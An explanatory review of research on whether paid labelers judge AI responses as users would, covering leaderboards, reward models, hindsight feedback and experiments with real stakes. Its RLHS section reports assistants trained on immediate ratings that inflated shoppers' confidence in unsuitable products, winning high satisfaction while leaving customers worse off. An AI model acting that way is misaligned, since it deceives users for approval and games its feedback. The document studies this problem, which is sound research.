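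These cases don't support the idea that outsiders generally like long responses more than users do. Users were dissatisfied with short replies more often than with long ones. But there are only a few examples, and human helpers typing their answers probably wrote less than a chatbot would. Users' patience also varied, and an outsider can't easily guess it from a transcript.

Chu and colleagues also tried to predict which of two conversations the same user had found satisfying. Their models were right 86% to 88% of the time using the user's own ratings of individual replies, and 65% to 70% of the time using outsiders' ratings of the same replies. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Some of the difference is expected, because users who liked a conversation may have rated all its replies generously.

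#### Summaries to read and summaries to edit

*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) compared GPT-3-era models in tasks where people worked with the output. In one task, 39 crowd workers corrected summaries of news articles. Eighteen others judged the quality of some of the original summaries without having to edit them.

The outsiders rated 89% of the summaries from a small model, TextBabbage, as consistent with the article, compared with 65% for the larger TextDavinci. They also gave TextBabbage the highest score for relevance, by a small margin. But the people who edited the summaries rated TextDavinci as more helpful (4.2 out of 5, against 3.4) and changed fewer words in its summaries, an average of 12 per summary compared with 16 for TextBabbage.

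TextBabbage copied much longer passages from the articles. Copying makes it easy to stay consistent but may leave more editing to do. The two groups also answered different questions, since the outsiders rated particular qualities and the editors rated overall helpfulness. A labeler whose guidelines emphasize accuracy could therefore favor TextBabbage without making a mistake, and the developer would still get the model that editors found less useful.

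Users may also misjudge how much a model helps them. In another of the team's tasks, people solved crosswords with a model's help and consistently found TextDavinci the most helpful. But on one puzzle, they filled in fewer correct letters with it than with other models. Lee and colleagues suggest that fluent but false answers may have seemed helpful.

None of these three studies covers an assistant like those in use in 2026, so their figures don't estimate the present gap between labelers and users. When every model writes fluently, none may stand out as clearly as the weakest chatbots did. The correlation across systems could then fall below 0.97 even if outsiders judged individual conversations as well as before.

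### Why reward models are more exposed than leaderboards

People can disagree about most individual responses and still agree about which model is better. Suppose users prefer model X's response to model Y's on 60% of requests, and so do outsiders, but the two groups' choices are otherwise unrelated. They agree on a request with a probability of

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%

This is barely better than chance. Yet after 1,000 requests, each group's result would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, and both groups would almost certainly put X first. A leaderboard ranks models by their average results, so X's position depends only on the 60%, not on which requests it won.

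A reward model does need this information, because it scores different responses to the same request. In the following invented example, each request has a short and a long answer. Half the requests are quick questions and half are research questions.

| Type of request | Users who prefer the short answer | Outsiders who prefer the short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quick questions | 80% | 50% |
| Research questions | 20% | 50% |
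| All requests | 50% | 50% |

A leaderboard comparing a model that always answers briefly with one that always answers at length would show a tie whichever group judged, because the outsiders' errors on quick questions and research questions cancel in the average. The errors do not cancel when the choices are used to train a reward model. A reward model trained on users' choices would learn to favor short answers to quick questions and long answers to research questions, and an assistant that followed it would give 80% of users the answer they prefer. One trained on outsiders' choices would learn that length makes no difference, and an assistant that followed it would give only 50% of users the answer they prefer.

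As with inconsistent labelers, random errors would do less harm than a pattern like this one, in which outsiders misread whole types of question. Owners' labels cannot remove every such error, though, because the reward model's input is the same request the outsider sees. If the Lisbon request doesn't mention the nap, nothing in that input explains why a parent chose the plan with a break at one o'clock, and training on that choice does little to help the model predict what the next family wants. Owners' labels help most when many people who write similar requests want similar things, such as travel times when they ask whether an airport is in Paris.

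A leaderboard may rank the wrong model first if outsiders consistently overvalue something that model does in every response, because the errors won't cancel out. TextBabbage's lead on consistency and relevance may be an example. Leaderboards also become less reliable once developers adjust their systems to one set of judges. Parry and colleagues found that search systems built on large language models, or trained to imitate them, changed rank most when new people judged the results. They suspect that some systems had adapted to the original judges' opinions, although these systems' sensitivity to the order in which they receive documents could also explain some of the changes.

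They also scored their new judges as search engines, using the original judgments as the standard. On a measure where 1 is a perfect ranking, the best combination of new judges scored 0.81, and the leading systems had already reached 0.78 to 0.80. A system that scored much higher might be matching the original judges' particular tastes rather than finding better results. The same could happen to an assistant whose developer keeps training it to satisfy one group of labelers.

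## Experiments in which judging AI output has a cost or a result

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that pays labelers to compare model responses and varies only whether their choices have consequences for them. The closest experiments either put a price on AI text or measure how well people do after relying on AI output.

### Ratings and bids for the same story

In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 people in the United States the same short story about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. GPT-4 had written it in the style of the author Jason Brown. The researchers told half the participants that ChatGPT had written it and let the other half believe Brown had.

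The story stopped in the middle, and participants bid for the ending by stating how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up and how many minutes (up to six) they would spend copying out text. A random draw then selected either money or work and set the amount required. Anyone who had bid at least that amount read the ending and gave up that much money or did that much copying. As in Ding's lottery for music players, bidding honestly was the best strategy. Participants then rated the story, with nothing at stake.

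| Outcome | Average when Brown was the supposed author | Change with the AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Highest payment for the ending | 18.0 cents | −0.2 cents |
| Longest work for the ending | 2.34 minutes | −0.04 minutes |
| Time spent reading the first part | 162 seconds | −4 seconds |
| "The narrator sounds authentic" (0 to 10) | 6.9 | −0.8 |
| Deserves a top literary journal (0 to 10) | 4.6 | −0.8 |

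The AI label clearly lowered ratings, by 0.28 standard deviations on an index of all seven, but the differences in payment, work and reading time could easily be due to chance. People's stated judgment of AI text can apparently change without a matching change in the money, work or time they will give up for it.

However, the experiment was not precise enough to establish this firmly. Participants whose ratings were one standard deviation higher bid 4.8 cents more on average. If ratings affect bids at that rate, a 0.28 standard deviation drop in ratings should lower bids by 1.3 cents (0.28 × 4.8). The measured drop of 0.2 cents has a margin of error of about 2.5 cents, so the data are also consistent with the expected drop. The two questions also differ, since a reader may think a story unfit for a literary journal and still want to know how it ends.

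Abel and Johnson also asked participants whether they would have bid differently if the other author had written the story. 36.6% said they would have paid more for a human's work, and 1.5% said they would have paid more for AI writing. Among the 36.6%, those who saw the AI label rated the story half a standard deviation lower than those who believed Brown had written it, but both groups bid about the same. This is closer to hypothetical bias in the strict sense, because it compares what people say they would pay with what similar people actually bid.

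Even so, the hypothetical question made people think about both the human and the AI author, while each real bid concerned only one. Someone might pay extra for human writing when comparing it with AI writing, but not think to do so when considering only one. Labelers always see responses side by side, whereas users usually see only one. If seeing responses side by side changes what people value, giving labelers a stake in their choices would not be enough to make them choose as users would.

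Nobody in the experiment compared two texts, and only the label varied. Labelers usually don't know which model wrote a response, so the result provides little evidence about how they choose. At most, it suggests that a cue can lower a text's marks without making people less willing to spend time on it.

### Judging before and after the result

A labeler usually judges advice before anyone has followed it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that training on these judgments rewards an assistant for raising people's expectations. They define a conversation's foresight value as the gain a person expects, based on what they believe after talking to the assistant. Its hindsight value is the expected gain according to a separate prediction of what will happen, which ignores the assistant's claims.

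Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution. A suitable one is worth 1 to them and an unsuitable one −1. The chance that a particular model has 8K is really 10%, but after the assistant recommends it, the shopper is 95% sure. If they buy it,

foresight value = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90

hindsight value = 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × (−1) = −0.80

Making the shopper more confident raises the first number even though the television is no better, while the second rises only if the shopper makes a better choice. Simulated outcomes can therefore be useful for training even if they are sometimes wrong, as long as the assistant's claims don't influence them.

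Liang and colleagues tested the idea in simulations of shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. The assistant knew the features and prices of three options, and the customer had to ask about them. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase lacked the required feature scored −1. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. Paying $1,500 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one cost $1,200 would score 0.8.

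In the shopping simulation, a larger language model played the customer and chose between pairs of conversations. The researchers trained one assistant on choices made immediately after the conversations. Its average satisfaction rating was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' true score was −0.71. They trained another assistant on choices made after the simulated customer learned whether the purchase met the requirement. Its satisfaction rating was only 0.41, but the true score rose to 0.18.

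The team then had 200 people on Prolific shop with one of two assistants trained in these ways. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5, learned whether their purchase had the required feature, and rated the service again. Those who had bought nothing received no new information. Buyers could also say that they would return the item, which the researchers counted as regret.

| Measure | Assistant trained on immediate choices | Assistant trained on choices made with hindsight |
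|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings gave almost no sign of which assistant was better. Participants knew more by the second rating, but nothing was at stake in either one, so the drop from 3.74 to 2.65 is not hypothetical bias. The researchers had assigned each participant a requirement and paid everyone $1.10, and nobody received a television.

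The two effects can occur separately or together:

| | Judges before the result | Judges after the result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing at stake | Ordinary labeler | Labeler who sees a simulated result |
| Must live with the choice | User who rates a reply immediately | User who rates it after acting on it |

Liang and colleagues compared the columns, so they did not measure hypothetical bias, which is a difference between the rows. A real user who gives a thumbs-up as soon as a reply appears can make the same mistake as a labeler. Real stakes might reduce this error, since someone about to spend $1,500 might check the specifications elsewhere. Participants in the study couldn't, because the assistant was their only source of information.

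Mistakes can still go unnoticed in hindsight. In one simulated conversation, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but an assistant trained with hindsight called the $950 one the only suitable option. The customer would learn that the dishwasher had adjustable racks but not that a cheaper one had them too, and a real owner might never find out either.

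### Whether people work better with what they prefer

Researchers can test foresight more directly when a task has a measurable result, as programming does. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 people, mostly computer science students, 35 minutes to solve short programming tasks. Some worked without AI, and the others each used one of seven models, all now obsolete. The models either suggested code as the person typed (autocomplete) or answered questions in a chat window. The table's time column combines the autocomplete and chat versions and compares them with the average of 400 seconds per task without AI.

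| Model family | Change in time per task | Autocomplete suggestions accepted | Chat replies from which people copied code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | +10 seconds | 9% | 29% |
| CodeLlama-34b | −64 seconds | 5% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% | 35% |

Participants used the least code from CodeLlama-34b, although they worked faster with it than with CodeLlama-7b. Some complained that its autocomplete suggestions ignored the surrounding code. Its chat version also took about 10 seconds to reply, twice as long as the others.

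Mozannar and colleagues conclude that preferences did not track performance, but their evidence is weak. GPT-3.5 came first on every measure in the table. The mismatch comes from the two CodeLlama models, whose acceptance and copying rates were so close that the differences could be due to chance. Only about 25 to 35 people used each model, and nobody compared two models directly.

Another measure, how often accepted suggestions were still in the person's code 15, 30 and 60 seconds later, matched working time better. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b remained more often than those from CodeLlama-7b. Programmers often accept a suggestion just to see it formatted and then delete it, so keeping the code reflects a later and better-informed judgment.

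#### Choosing a plan and then following one

In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) had people both compare and use AI responses. In their study, called Planorama, 126 people answered math and trivia questions with a calculator or web search. For each question, they saw two AI-written plans and picked the one they thought would help them answer faster or more accurately. The researchers then gave them one of the two plans at random, regardless of which they had picked.

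About seven people followed each plan. The researchers combined accuracy and speed into a measure of helpfulness, adjusted for each person's skill. The plan that most people preferred was the more helpful one for 52.0% of math questions and 55.7% of trivia questions, compared with 50% for guessing. People did about equally well with the plan they had personally preferred and the one they had rejected, so differences in taste don't explain the result.

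In one trivia question, people had to find the country where the Auckland Aces' sport originated. Most preferred a plan with a single search, but when one person tried it, the search led to an irrelevant page. The other plan used two smaller searches, and everyone who followed it answered correctly. The weakness of the preferred plan was hard to see without trying it. In general, people preferred plans with fewer steps. Having fewer steps helped with trivia but made no detectable difference in math.

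Some of the mismatch is noise. With about 150 questions of each kind, the percentages have a margin of error of about 8 points. The helpfulness measure is also imprecise. If 80% of people would succeed with one plan and 60% with the other, testing each plan on seven people would put the better one ahead only about 80% of the time. In such cases, someone who always picked the better plan would appear to be right about 80% of the time, and the participants scored well below that.

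#### Feeling productive and getting more done

Studies of coding assistants have found a related mismatch between people's opinions and measured results. *Conversational AI as a Coding Assistant* (2025) describes early research by Vaithilingam and colleagues in which most programmers wanted to use GitHub Copilot for everyday work, although the measured gain in speed was small. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed research on coding assistants and productivity. Findings based on people's opinions were mostly positive, while objective and statistically tested results included many more neutral and negative ones.

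These studies mainly concern how much assistants help, not which one helps most. A programmer who overestimates every assistant by the same amount will still pick the best one. Planorama is stronger evidence of a problem for preference annotation because its participants chose between two responses to the same question.

### People who know their choices will train an AI

Another set of experiments, not on preference annotation, varied what people believed would result from their choices. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither player gets anything. Participants responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. They received a bonus of 5% of their winnings from one randomly drawn round, so rejecting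 a $3 offer cost 15 cents if that round was drawn and less than a cent on average.

The researchers told some participants that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session. This group rejected more unfair offers (those of $3 or less) than a control group that heard nothing about training. In a second experiment, some participants learned that only other people would face the AI. This group also rejected more unfair offers than the control group, and did not differ detectably from participants who expected to face the AI themselves.

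Knowing that an AI will learn from a choice can therefore change the choice, even if the person never uses that AI. But the change doesn't necessarily bring labels closer to users' preferences. Participants shifted from the choices they would have made in an ordinary game toward the behavior they wanted the AI to learn. A labeler who thinks about training might likewise choose the response they want everyone to receive instead of the one they would use themselves.

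The experiment does not completely isolate this belief. Participants in the training groups also saw a picture of a webcam and a reminder about AI training in every round, so feeling watched may have contributed.

A follow-up, *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), reports five studies with the same pattern. People who had trained an AI still played differently when they returned and learned that their choices would no longer be used for training. An experiment on labelers should therefore not move anyone from a group with consequences to one without.

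### An annotation task with real consequences

Incentive-aligned annotation would work best if labelers judged responses to their own requests, because they would then have a use for the answers. An experiment could run as follows:

1. Each of 300 people who already use an AI assistant submits 20 requests they expect to need answered that week.
2. Two models answer each request. The screen hides the models' names and shuffles the order of the responses.
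3. The researchers randomly assign half the people to a group with consequences. Both groups receive the same pay and guidelines, but only this group learns that one of its choices will take effect.
4. Everyone marks the better response in each pair.
5. For each person in the group with consequences, the researchers draw one of the 20 pairs and carry out the choice.
6. A week later, participants who have acted on a response judge that pair again.

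Because people in both groups judge responses to their own requests, a difference between the groups' first marks would come from the consequences. The researchers must collect the requests before assigning the groups, since people who expect to have to act on a response might submit easier requests. The second marks would show how much people learn from acting on a response, but would provide little information about responses nobody tried.

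To see whether weights differ, the researchers could compare how often each group chooses the longer or more confident response. Suppose one group picks the longer response 60% of the time and the other 55%. An 80% chance of detecting this difference requires about 1,530 independent comparisons per group. Each person's choices are related, however. With a correlation of 0.05 between them and 20 choices per person, the requirement rises by a factor of

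1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95

That is about 2,980 comparisons, or 150 people, in each group.

#### Carrying out the choice

The simplest way to give the choice a consequence is to have participants act on the answer they chose, such as by sending the email or running the code. But by then they have read both answers and can use the rejected one anyway. The restaurant experiment didn't have this problem because reading a description of a meal didn't give diners the meal.

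Abel and Johnson avoided this problem by withholding the end of the story. Researchers could similarly show part of each of two reports and deliver only the chosen one in full, but labelers normally judge complete responses. For travel plans, an AI agent could show both itineraries in full and book only the chosen one. The family going to Lisbon would then have a good reason to check whether the schedule left time for a nap.

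An experiment could also make the model behind the chosen response the participant's assistant for a week. Reading both responses would no longer defeat the purpose, but participants might gain by marking dishonestly. Suppose a programmer recognizes one model by its style and knows that it writes better code, but the other model writes a better birthday poem. Marking that poem as better creates a 1 in 20 chance of spending the week with the model that is worse at code, so the programmer would do better to mark the worse poem as better. Limiting the chosen model to requests of the same kind would reduce this problem, as would using many models that participants can't easily recognize.

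A week with a particular model may also be too weak a consequence. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 developers who lost access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for 19 days because of a US export control directive, and compared them with 8,908 who had never used it. Most of the developers who lost access switched to Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on a coding benchmark.

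Access to Fable 5 raised the share of proposed code changes merged into a project within seven days by 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 4.3). If a stronger model makes so little difference, the prospect of a week with the weaker one may not lead people to compare responses more carefully.

Code acceptance is a crude measure, though. Before Fable 5 came out, about 93% of these developers' changes were already accepted within a week, and developers approved almost all of their own changes. They may still have cared about delays, extra corrections or how pleasant the model was to use. Hua also compared models by benchmark scores and did not ask which one the developers preferred.

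#### Stakes that are too small or too large

If the better response is worth $2 more to the participant, a wrong mark on one of 20 pairs costs them 10 cents on average. That may be enough to affect their attention, since people in the food-processor experiment responded to expected losses of less than 5 cents. Stakes this small would not show how participants choose when a mistake could be serious.

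*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) discusses an experiment by Holt and Laury in which people chose between gambles. When the choices were hypothetical, people were about equally cautious with small and large amounts. With real money, they became more cautious as the amounts grew. A labeler may therefore overrate the kind of response that is usually excellent but occasionally causes serious harm, and a stake of 10 cents might not correct this. Researchers can't ethically raise the stakes by requiring people to follow doubtful medical or financial advice, so an experiment with real consequences could cover only requests where mistakes do limited damage.

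Participants could also ignore the chosen response and consult another assistant. This would matter most if they already planned to do so when they marked the responses, because their choices would then have few consequences for them. Researchers could ask participants afterwards whether they had expected to do this. They should also make clear that the draw affects only the participant's own answer or assistant. Otherwise, participants might use their marks to teach a model, as people used their choices in the ultimatum game.

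#### A smaller test with assigned questions

Participants in Planorama had some reason to want a good plan, since the 12 most accurate and fastest won $50 each, but their picks did not affect which plan they received. Letting their picks decide the plan would be a small change, and it could test the effect of consequences without asking people for their own requests.

In a new version, researchers could tell half the participants that they have a four-in-five chance of getting the plan they prefer, and still give the other half a plan at random. Some people in the first group would get the plan they rejected, so researchers could still measure how helpful both plans were. If the first group picked the more helpful plan more often than the second, consequences would have improved its choices. If both groups still picked it about 54% of the time, stakes of this size would not be enough to overcome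 the difficulty of predicting which plan would work.

Detecting an increase from 54% to 60% would take about 1,060 independent picks per group, and the original study collected 5,584 in total. The test would work only for tasks with a measurable result, which excludes much of what labelers judge, such as poems and personal advice.

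## Choices made in the middle of real use

Some chatbots and coding tools show users two responses during their own work and then continue with the one they pick. These in-use comparisons give each choice a small consequence. A person who chooses the weaker of two draft letters and then types "make it warmer" gets a warmer version of the weaker letter. A programmer who accepts the weaker of two pieces of code has to repair it.

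Choosing between responses during real use resembles incentive alignment, except that every choice takes effect immediately, rather than just one drawn at random. Very little is usually at stake, though, because the user can still copy from the rejected response or ask again.

Users also judge responses to their own requests, without a client's guidelines and usually without pay, so a difference between their rankings and labelers' would not by itself show that facing consequences changes how people choose.

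### Chatbot Arena, between testing and use

Chatbot Arena falls between paid annotation and in-use comparison. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the public website, which later became LMArena and then Arena. In its battle mode, visitors type a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names and draws a new pair, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

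LMArena's voters write their own requests and receive no pay. LMArena argues that this makes the votes good, because they come from genuine interest. But it also says its community is there "to explore the best and newest AI models". Someone who types a riddle to see which model gets it wrong doesn't need the answer. People who want something done can use the site's direct mode, which has one model and no voting. By June 2026, Arena (2026) had collected more than 700 million conversations and 82 million votes, or about one vote for every eight or nine conversations.

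Since May 2025, a vote has also had a small consequence. Visitors can continue the conversation after voting, and both models in the next pair receive the winning response as context. But LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that about 70% of votes were the first in their session. Each session has only one first vote, so the other 30% of votes came from at most 43% of sessions (0.30/0.70), and at least 57% of sessions contained a single vote. In those sessions, the winner never affected another comparison.

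Keeping the winner's text also makes later votes harder to interpret. When LMArena counted every vote instead of only the first in each session, the scores of all Gemini models fell and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose. The Gemini models' scores fell less when the previous winner was also a Gemini model. A later vote therefore depends partly on how well a model continues from another model's text.

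Arena has since moved closer to ordinary use. In its Agent Mode, people work with a single agent on a long task, and Arena scores the models based on users' feedback and what happened during the task. In October 2026, Arena added comparisons between two images to some of these tasks, according to its *Product Changelog* (2026).

### Votes in the middle of a chat

Scale AI, which supplied labelers for both InstructGPT and HelpSteer3, runs a leaderboard called SEAL Showdown that relies on in-use comparisons. The voters are contributors to Outlier, Scale's platform for freelance work on AI training data. Scale gives them a chat app called Playground, which they use for everyday tasks (Gu, 2025, *Introducing SEAL Showdown*). A Scale manager says in Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) that voters are not paid to vote but get free access to models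 that would typically cost hundreds of dollars a month.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes how a vote works:

1. From time to time during a conversation, the app asks the user to compare two responses. The user can skip the comparison before seeing either one.
2. One response comes from the model the user is already talking to, and the other from a different model. The app hides the models' names and shows both responses as they arrive.
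3. The user chooses the left response, the right response, "both good" or "both bad".
4. The app reveals the names and continues the conversation from the winner. After a tie, it continues from the current model's response.
5. The app suggests switching to the winning model, but the user can ignore the suggestion.

The user's choice affects the rest of the conversation and perhaps which model the user talks to next. Because users must skip before they see the responses, they can't vote only on pairs with an obvious winner. But people in a hurry may skip more often, and they may be the ones who most need a good answer.

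About a third of the voters live in Asia, a quarter in North America and a fifth in Europe. Their median age is 31, and 89% have attended or are attending college. Most of their requests are questions, small talk or writing tasks, while coding accounts for 12%. About 60% of participants voted three times or fewer, so shortcuts learned through repetition should matter less here than in a labeling project like InstructGPT.

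The voters come from the workforce of Scale, a labeling company. If Scale also paid some of them to judge responses to other people's requests, it could compare labelers with users from the same workforce. But the voters may bring habits from their paid work, such as looking for completeness after applying guidelines about it.

#### Users also like long responses

Showdown's voters favored long responses. A response won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 English words) longer than the other response, and only 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. Assuming that the side of the screen a response appeared on didn't affect the votes, the remaining 13% were ties, and the longer response won about 77% of the comparisons that had a winner.

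Responses to everyday questions rarely differ this much in length. In the choice model, a 77% chance of being chosen corresponds to a difference in value of 1.21. If value rose in proportion to length, an extra 200 tokens would add about 0.12, and the longer response would be chosen 53% of the time.

These people preferred longer responses even though they had asked the questions themselves and had to continue from the response they chose. Hypothetical judging alone therefore does not explain the preference for length.

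Part of the preference may really be for content, since a longer response can answer more of the question. Scale's analysis allows for each model's overall strength, so the effect doesn't arise merely because better models write more. To do this, it adds style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(strength of A − strength of B + style effects)))

The style effects depend on differences in length, formatting and loading time. Adjusting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. But the formula doesn't separate padding from useful detail within a model's responses, so if users value the detail, the adjustment also removes credit for it.

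Users also favored responses that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users may unconsciously take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that something it didn't measure could explain the result. If people judge quality by the wait, they may also judge it by the length of the response.

The preference for longer answers may not extend to every task. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) examined 500 coding comparisons from Chatbot Arena and found that people preferred shorter explanations of code, while AI judges preferred longer ones.

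None of these results compares users' and labelers' taste for length on the same responses, so labelers could like length either more or less than users do. HelpSteer3's labelers, for example, had instructions to favor the shorter response when two seemed tied, which would push their ratings away from the preference that Showdown found.

### When annotators tested GPT-5 on purpose

In November 2025, Scale came close to directly comparing the two kinds of judging. After adding GPT-5, OpenAI's reasoning model, to Showdown, it found that users ranked the model far below its position on other benchmarks. Users also ranked it lower the more it reasoned before answering. GPT-5 Chat, a separate model tuned for conversation, ranked near the top.

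Scale AI wondered whether voting in the middle of a chat explained the result. According to its *SEAL Showdown* post on GPT-5, the company asked annotators to write requests specifically for comparing GPT-5 with other models, and then to judge the responses. The post gives the total as 846 comparisons, but the counts for individual opposing models add up to 918.

The table compares the annotators' results with the ranking from ordinary use, where GPT-5 came 18th out of 22. That ranking is not adjusted for style, to match the annotators' results. Equal ranks mean Scale could not clearly separate the models.

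| Opponent | Rank in ordinary use | GPT-5's win rate with annotators, excluding ties | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 28% | 74 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 | 26% | 82 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 6 | 31% | 84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 | 25% | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8 | 35% | 78 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 8 | 35% | 81 |
| Claude Opus 4 (thinking) | 10 | 35% | 79 |
| GPT-4.1 | 11 | 31% | 80 |
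| Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking) | 11 | 34% | 79 |
| o3 | 17 | 45% | 69 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20 | 46% | 78 |
| o4-mini | 20 | 53% | 55 |

GPT-5 lost to every opponent except o4-mini, as its low rank in ordinary use would suggest. Its results against o4-mini, Llama 4 Maverick and o3 were close enough to 50% that chance could explain which model won more often. Users had ranked these three models lowest of the twelve opponents. Ordering all twelve by how often they beat GPT-5 gives a Spearman correlation of about 0.77 with their ranks in ordinary use.

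The annotators may also have shared the users' taste in style. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which writes long responses, was GPT-5's hardest opponent in the annotators' test. It ranked eighth in ordinary use but 17th when Scale adjusted for style. Using the adjusted ranks for all twelve opponents lowers the correlation from 0.77 to about 0.29.

These results are modest evidence against a large labeler-user gap. Scale tested only one model, which it chose because the model had done badly. It also published no win rates from ordinary use to compare with the annotators'. If users preferred GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4 in 45% of comparisons and annotators preferred it in 35%, GPT-5 would lose in both settings despite a 10-percentage-point difference between the groups.

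The annotators also wrote the requests they judged, so the test covers only questions asked in order to evaluate a model, and the annotators never had to work out what a stranger wanted. Both results come from Scale, which recruits its voters from its own contributors. Scale also sells annotation, so it has a commercial interest in finding that paid annotators reach the same verdict as users.

### Accepting code while writing it

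A choice has a stronger consequence when the chosen response goes straight into a person's work. Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) built *Copilot Arena*, an extension for Visual Studio Code, a program for writing software. When a developer pauses, the extension shows two suggested continuations of the code, one above the other. Pressing Tab inserts the upper one, and Shift+Tab inserts the lower one. A developer who wants neither keeps typing.

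The extension waits until both suggestions are ready, so that neither model gains from being faster, and shows them in random order. Developers are not paid, but they get the suggestions for free. Over three months, 1,642 people cast 11,604 votes on ten models, which had produced more than 4.5 million suggestions. Most suggestions therefore never led to a vote. Developers were less likely to accept either suggestion when they had to wait longer for the pair.

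Chi and colleagues compared their ranking with several others:

| Compared with | Spearman correlation with Copilot Arena |
|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, coding requests | 0.62 |
| Chatbot Arena, all requests | 0.48 |
| Three benchmarks with fixed coding problems | 0.10, −0.10 and −0.15 |

Votes from people who were often only testing models thus predicted developers' choices better than automatic scores did. The estimates are rough because they rest on ten models at most, and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.62 runs from about 0 to 0.9. Five of the models were also similar in strength, so their order could easily change if the study were repeated.

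#### Different tasks or different stakes

Copilot Arena may disagree with Chatbot Arena because its users' choices have consequences. A developer has to work with the accepted code, while a visitor to the Chatbot Arena website can close the page. But the tasks also differ greatly. Every Copilot Arena suggestion continues existing code, and most fill a gap in the middle of it. Only 40% of Chatbot Arena's coding requests contain any code, and 2.6% involve filling a gap. Chatbot Arena users also ask for explanations, which automatic suggestions don't provide.

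Chi and colleagues attribute the differences between rankings to the mix of users and tasks. Their data supports this explanation, because rankings changed with the task even when every vote had the same kind of consequence. They compared votes on websites and servers with votes on algorithm problems like those in programming contests. Of the 90 win rates of one model against another, 28 (31%) changed by more than 16.6 percentage points. Only 6 (7%) changed that much between Python and other programming languages.

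Some of the 28 changes are probably noise. The ten models form 45 pairs, so the average pair received about 258 votes. Algorithm problems made up 18% of the data, or about 46 votes per pair, and a win rate based on 46 votes has a margin of error of 14 points. Still, the difference in tasks is large enough to explain much of the disagreement between rankings, even if the consequences of a choice had no effect on how people chose.

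A better test would have outsiders judge suggestions that developers had chosen between. Mittal and colleagues did this on a small scale while studying AI judges. Three engineers reviewed 30 pairs from each of three settings, and the researchers compared the engineers' majority choice with the original user's.

| Setting | Typical length of a response | Majority agreed with the user |
|---|---|---|
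| Suggestions in Copilot Arena | 108 characters | 83.3% |
| Edits that a developer had requested | 531 characters | 66.7% |
| Coding answers in Chatbot Arena | 5,491 characters | 70.0% |

Agreement was highest where the choice had the most immediate consequence. If consequences were the main source of disagreement, we would expect it to be lowest there. But the responses in that setting were also the shortest, and the engineers could see much of the code the developer had been working on. With only 30 pairs in each setting, the margins of error are 13 to 17 points.

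Mittal and colleagues may also have raised agreement in Copilot Arena by using only cases in which the developer had accepted the lower suggestion. They did this because developers who took the upper one might not have looked at the other, so it probably removed many careless votes. Nobody asked the developers to make the same choices again, so we don't know how consistent they were or how much agreement that consistency would have allowed.

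#### Coding agents and waiting time

Cognition, the company behind the code editor Windsurf, later built a comparison for agents that carry out whole programming tasks. In its Arena Mode, two agents work on the same request in the developer's own project. According to Cognition's *Windsurf Wave 14*, the developer can keep instructing both until one is clearly better and then choose it. Developers therefore have more time to find out whether the code works than if they voted on a first reply.

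Cognition's *Windsurf Arena Mode Leaderboard* warned readers not to expect the same results as on websites like Chatbot Arena, partly because the mix of tasks was different. The announcement's subtitle was "The People Want Speed". In the final results, from June 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 1,098 points, according to Cognition's *Arena Leaderboard* (2026). GPT-5.5 scored 1,022, only 7 more than Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and faster model.

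Showdown's users, by contrast, seemed to favor slower responses. Users may take a few extra seconds in a chat as a sign of careful thought, while a long wait for an agent holds up the developer's work. Labelers who receive finished responses don't wait in either case.

### Users who don't look closely

Consequences did not make Copilot Arena's users compare every pair carefully. They accepted the upper suggestion 86% of the time, although the order was random. Suppose that people who compared both suggestions chose the upper one half the time. The share of people who took the upper one regardless, d, would then satisfy

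d + (1 − d)/2 = 0.86

which gives d = 72%. Random order prevents this habit from favoring any model, but it hides differences between them. If 70% of careful users preferred model A, A would receive only 0.72 × 50% + 0.28 × 70%, or about 56%, of all votes.

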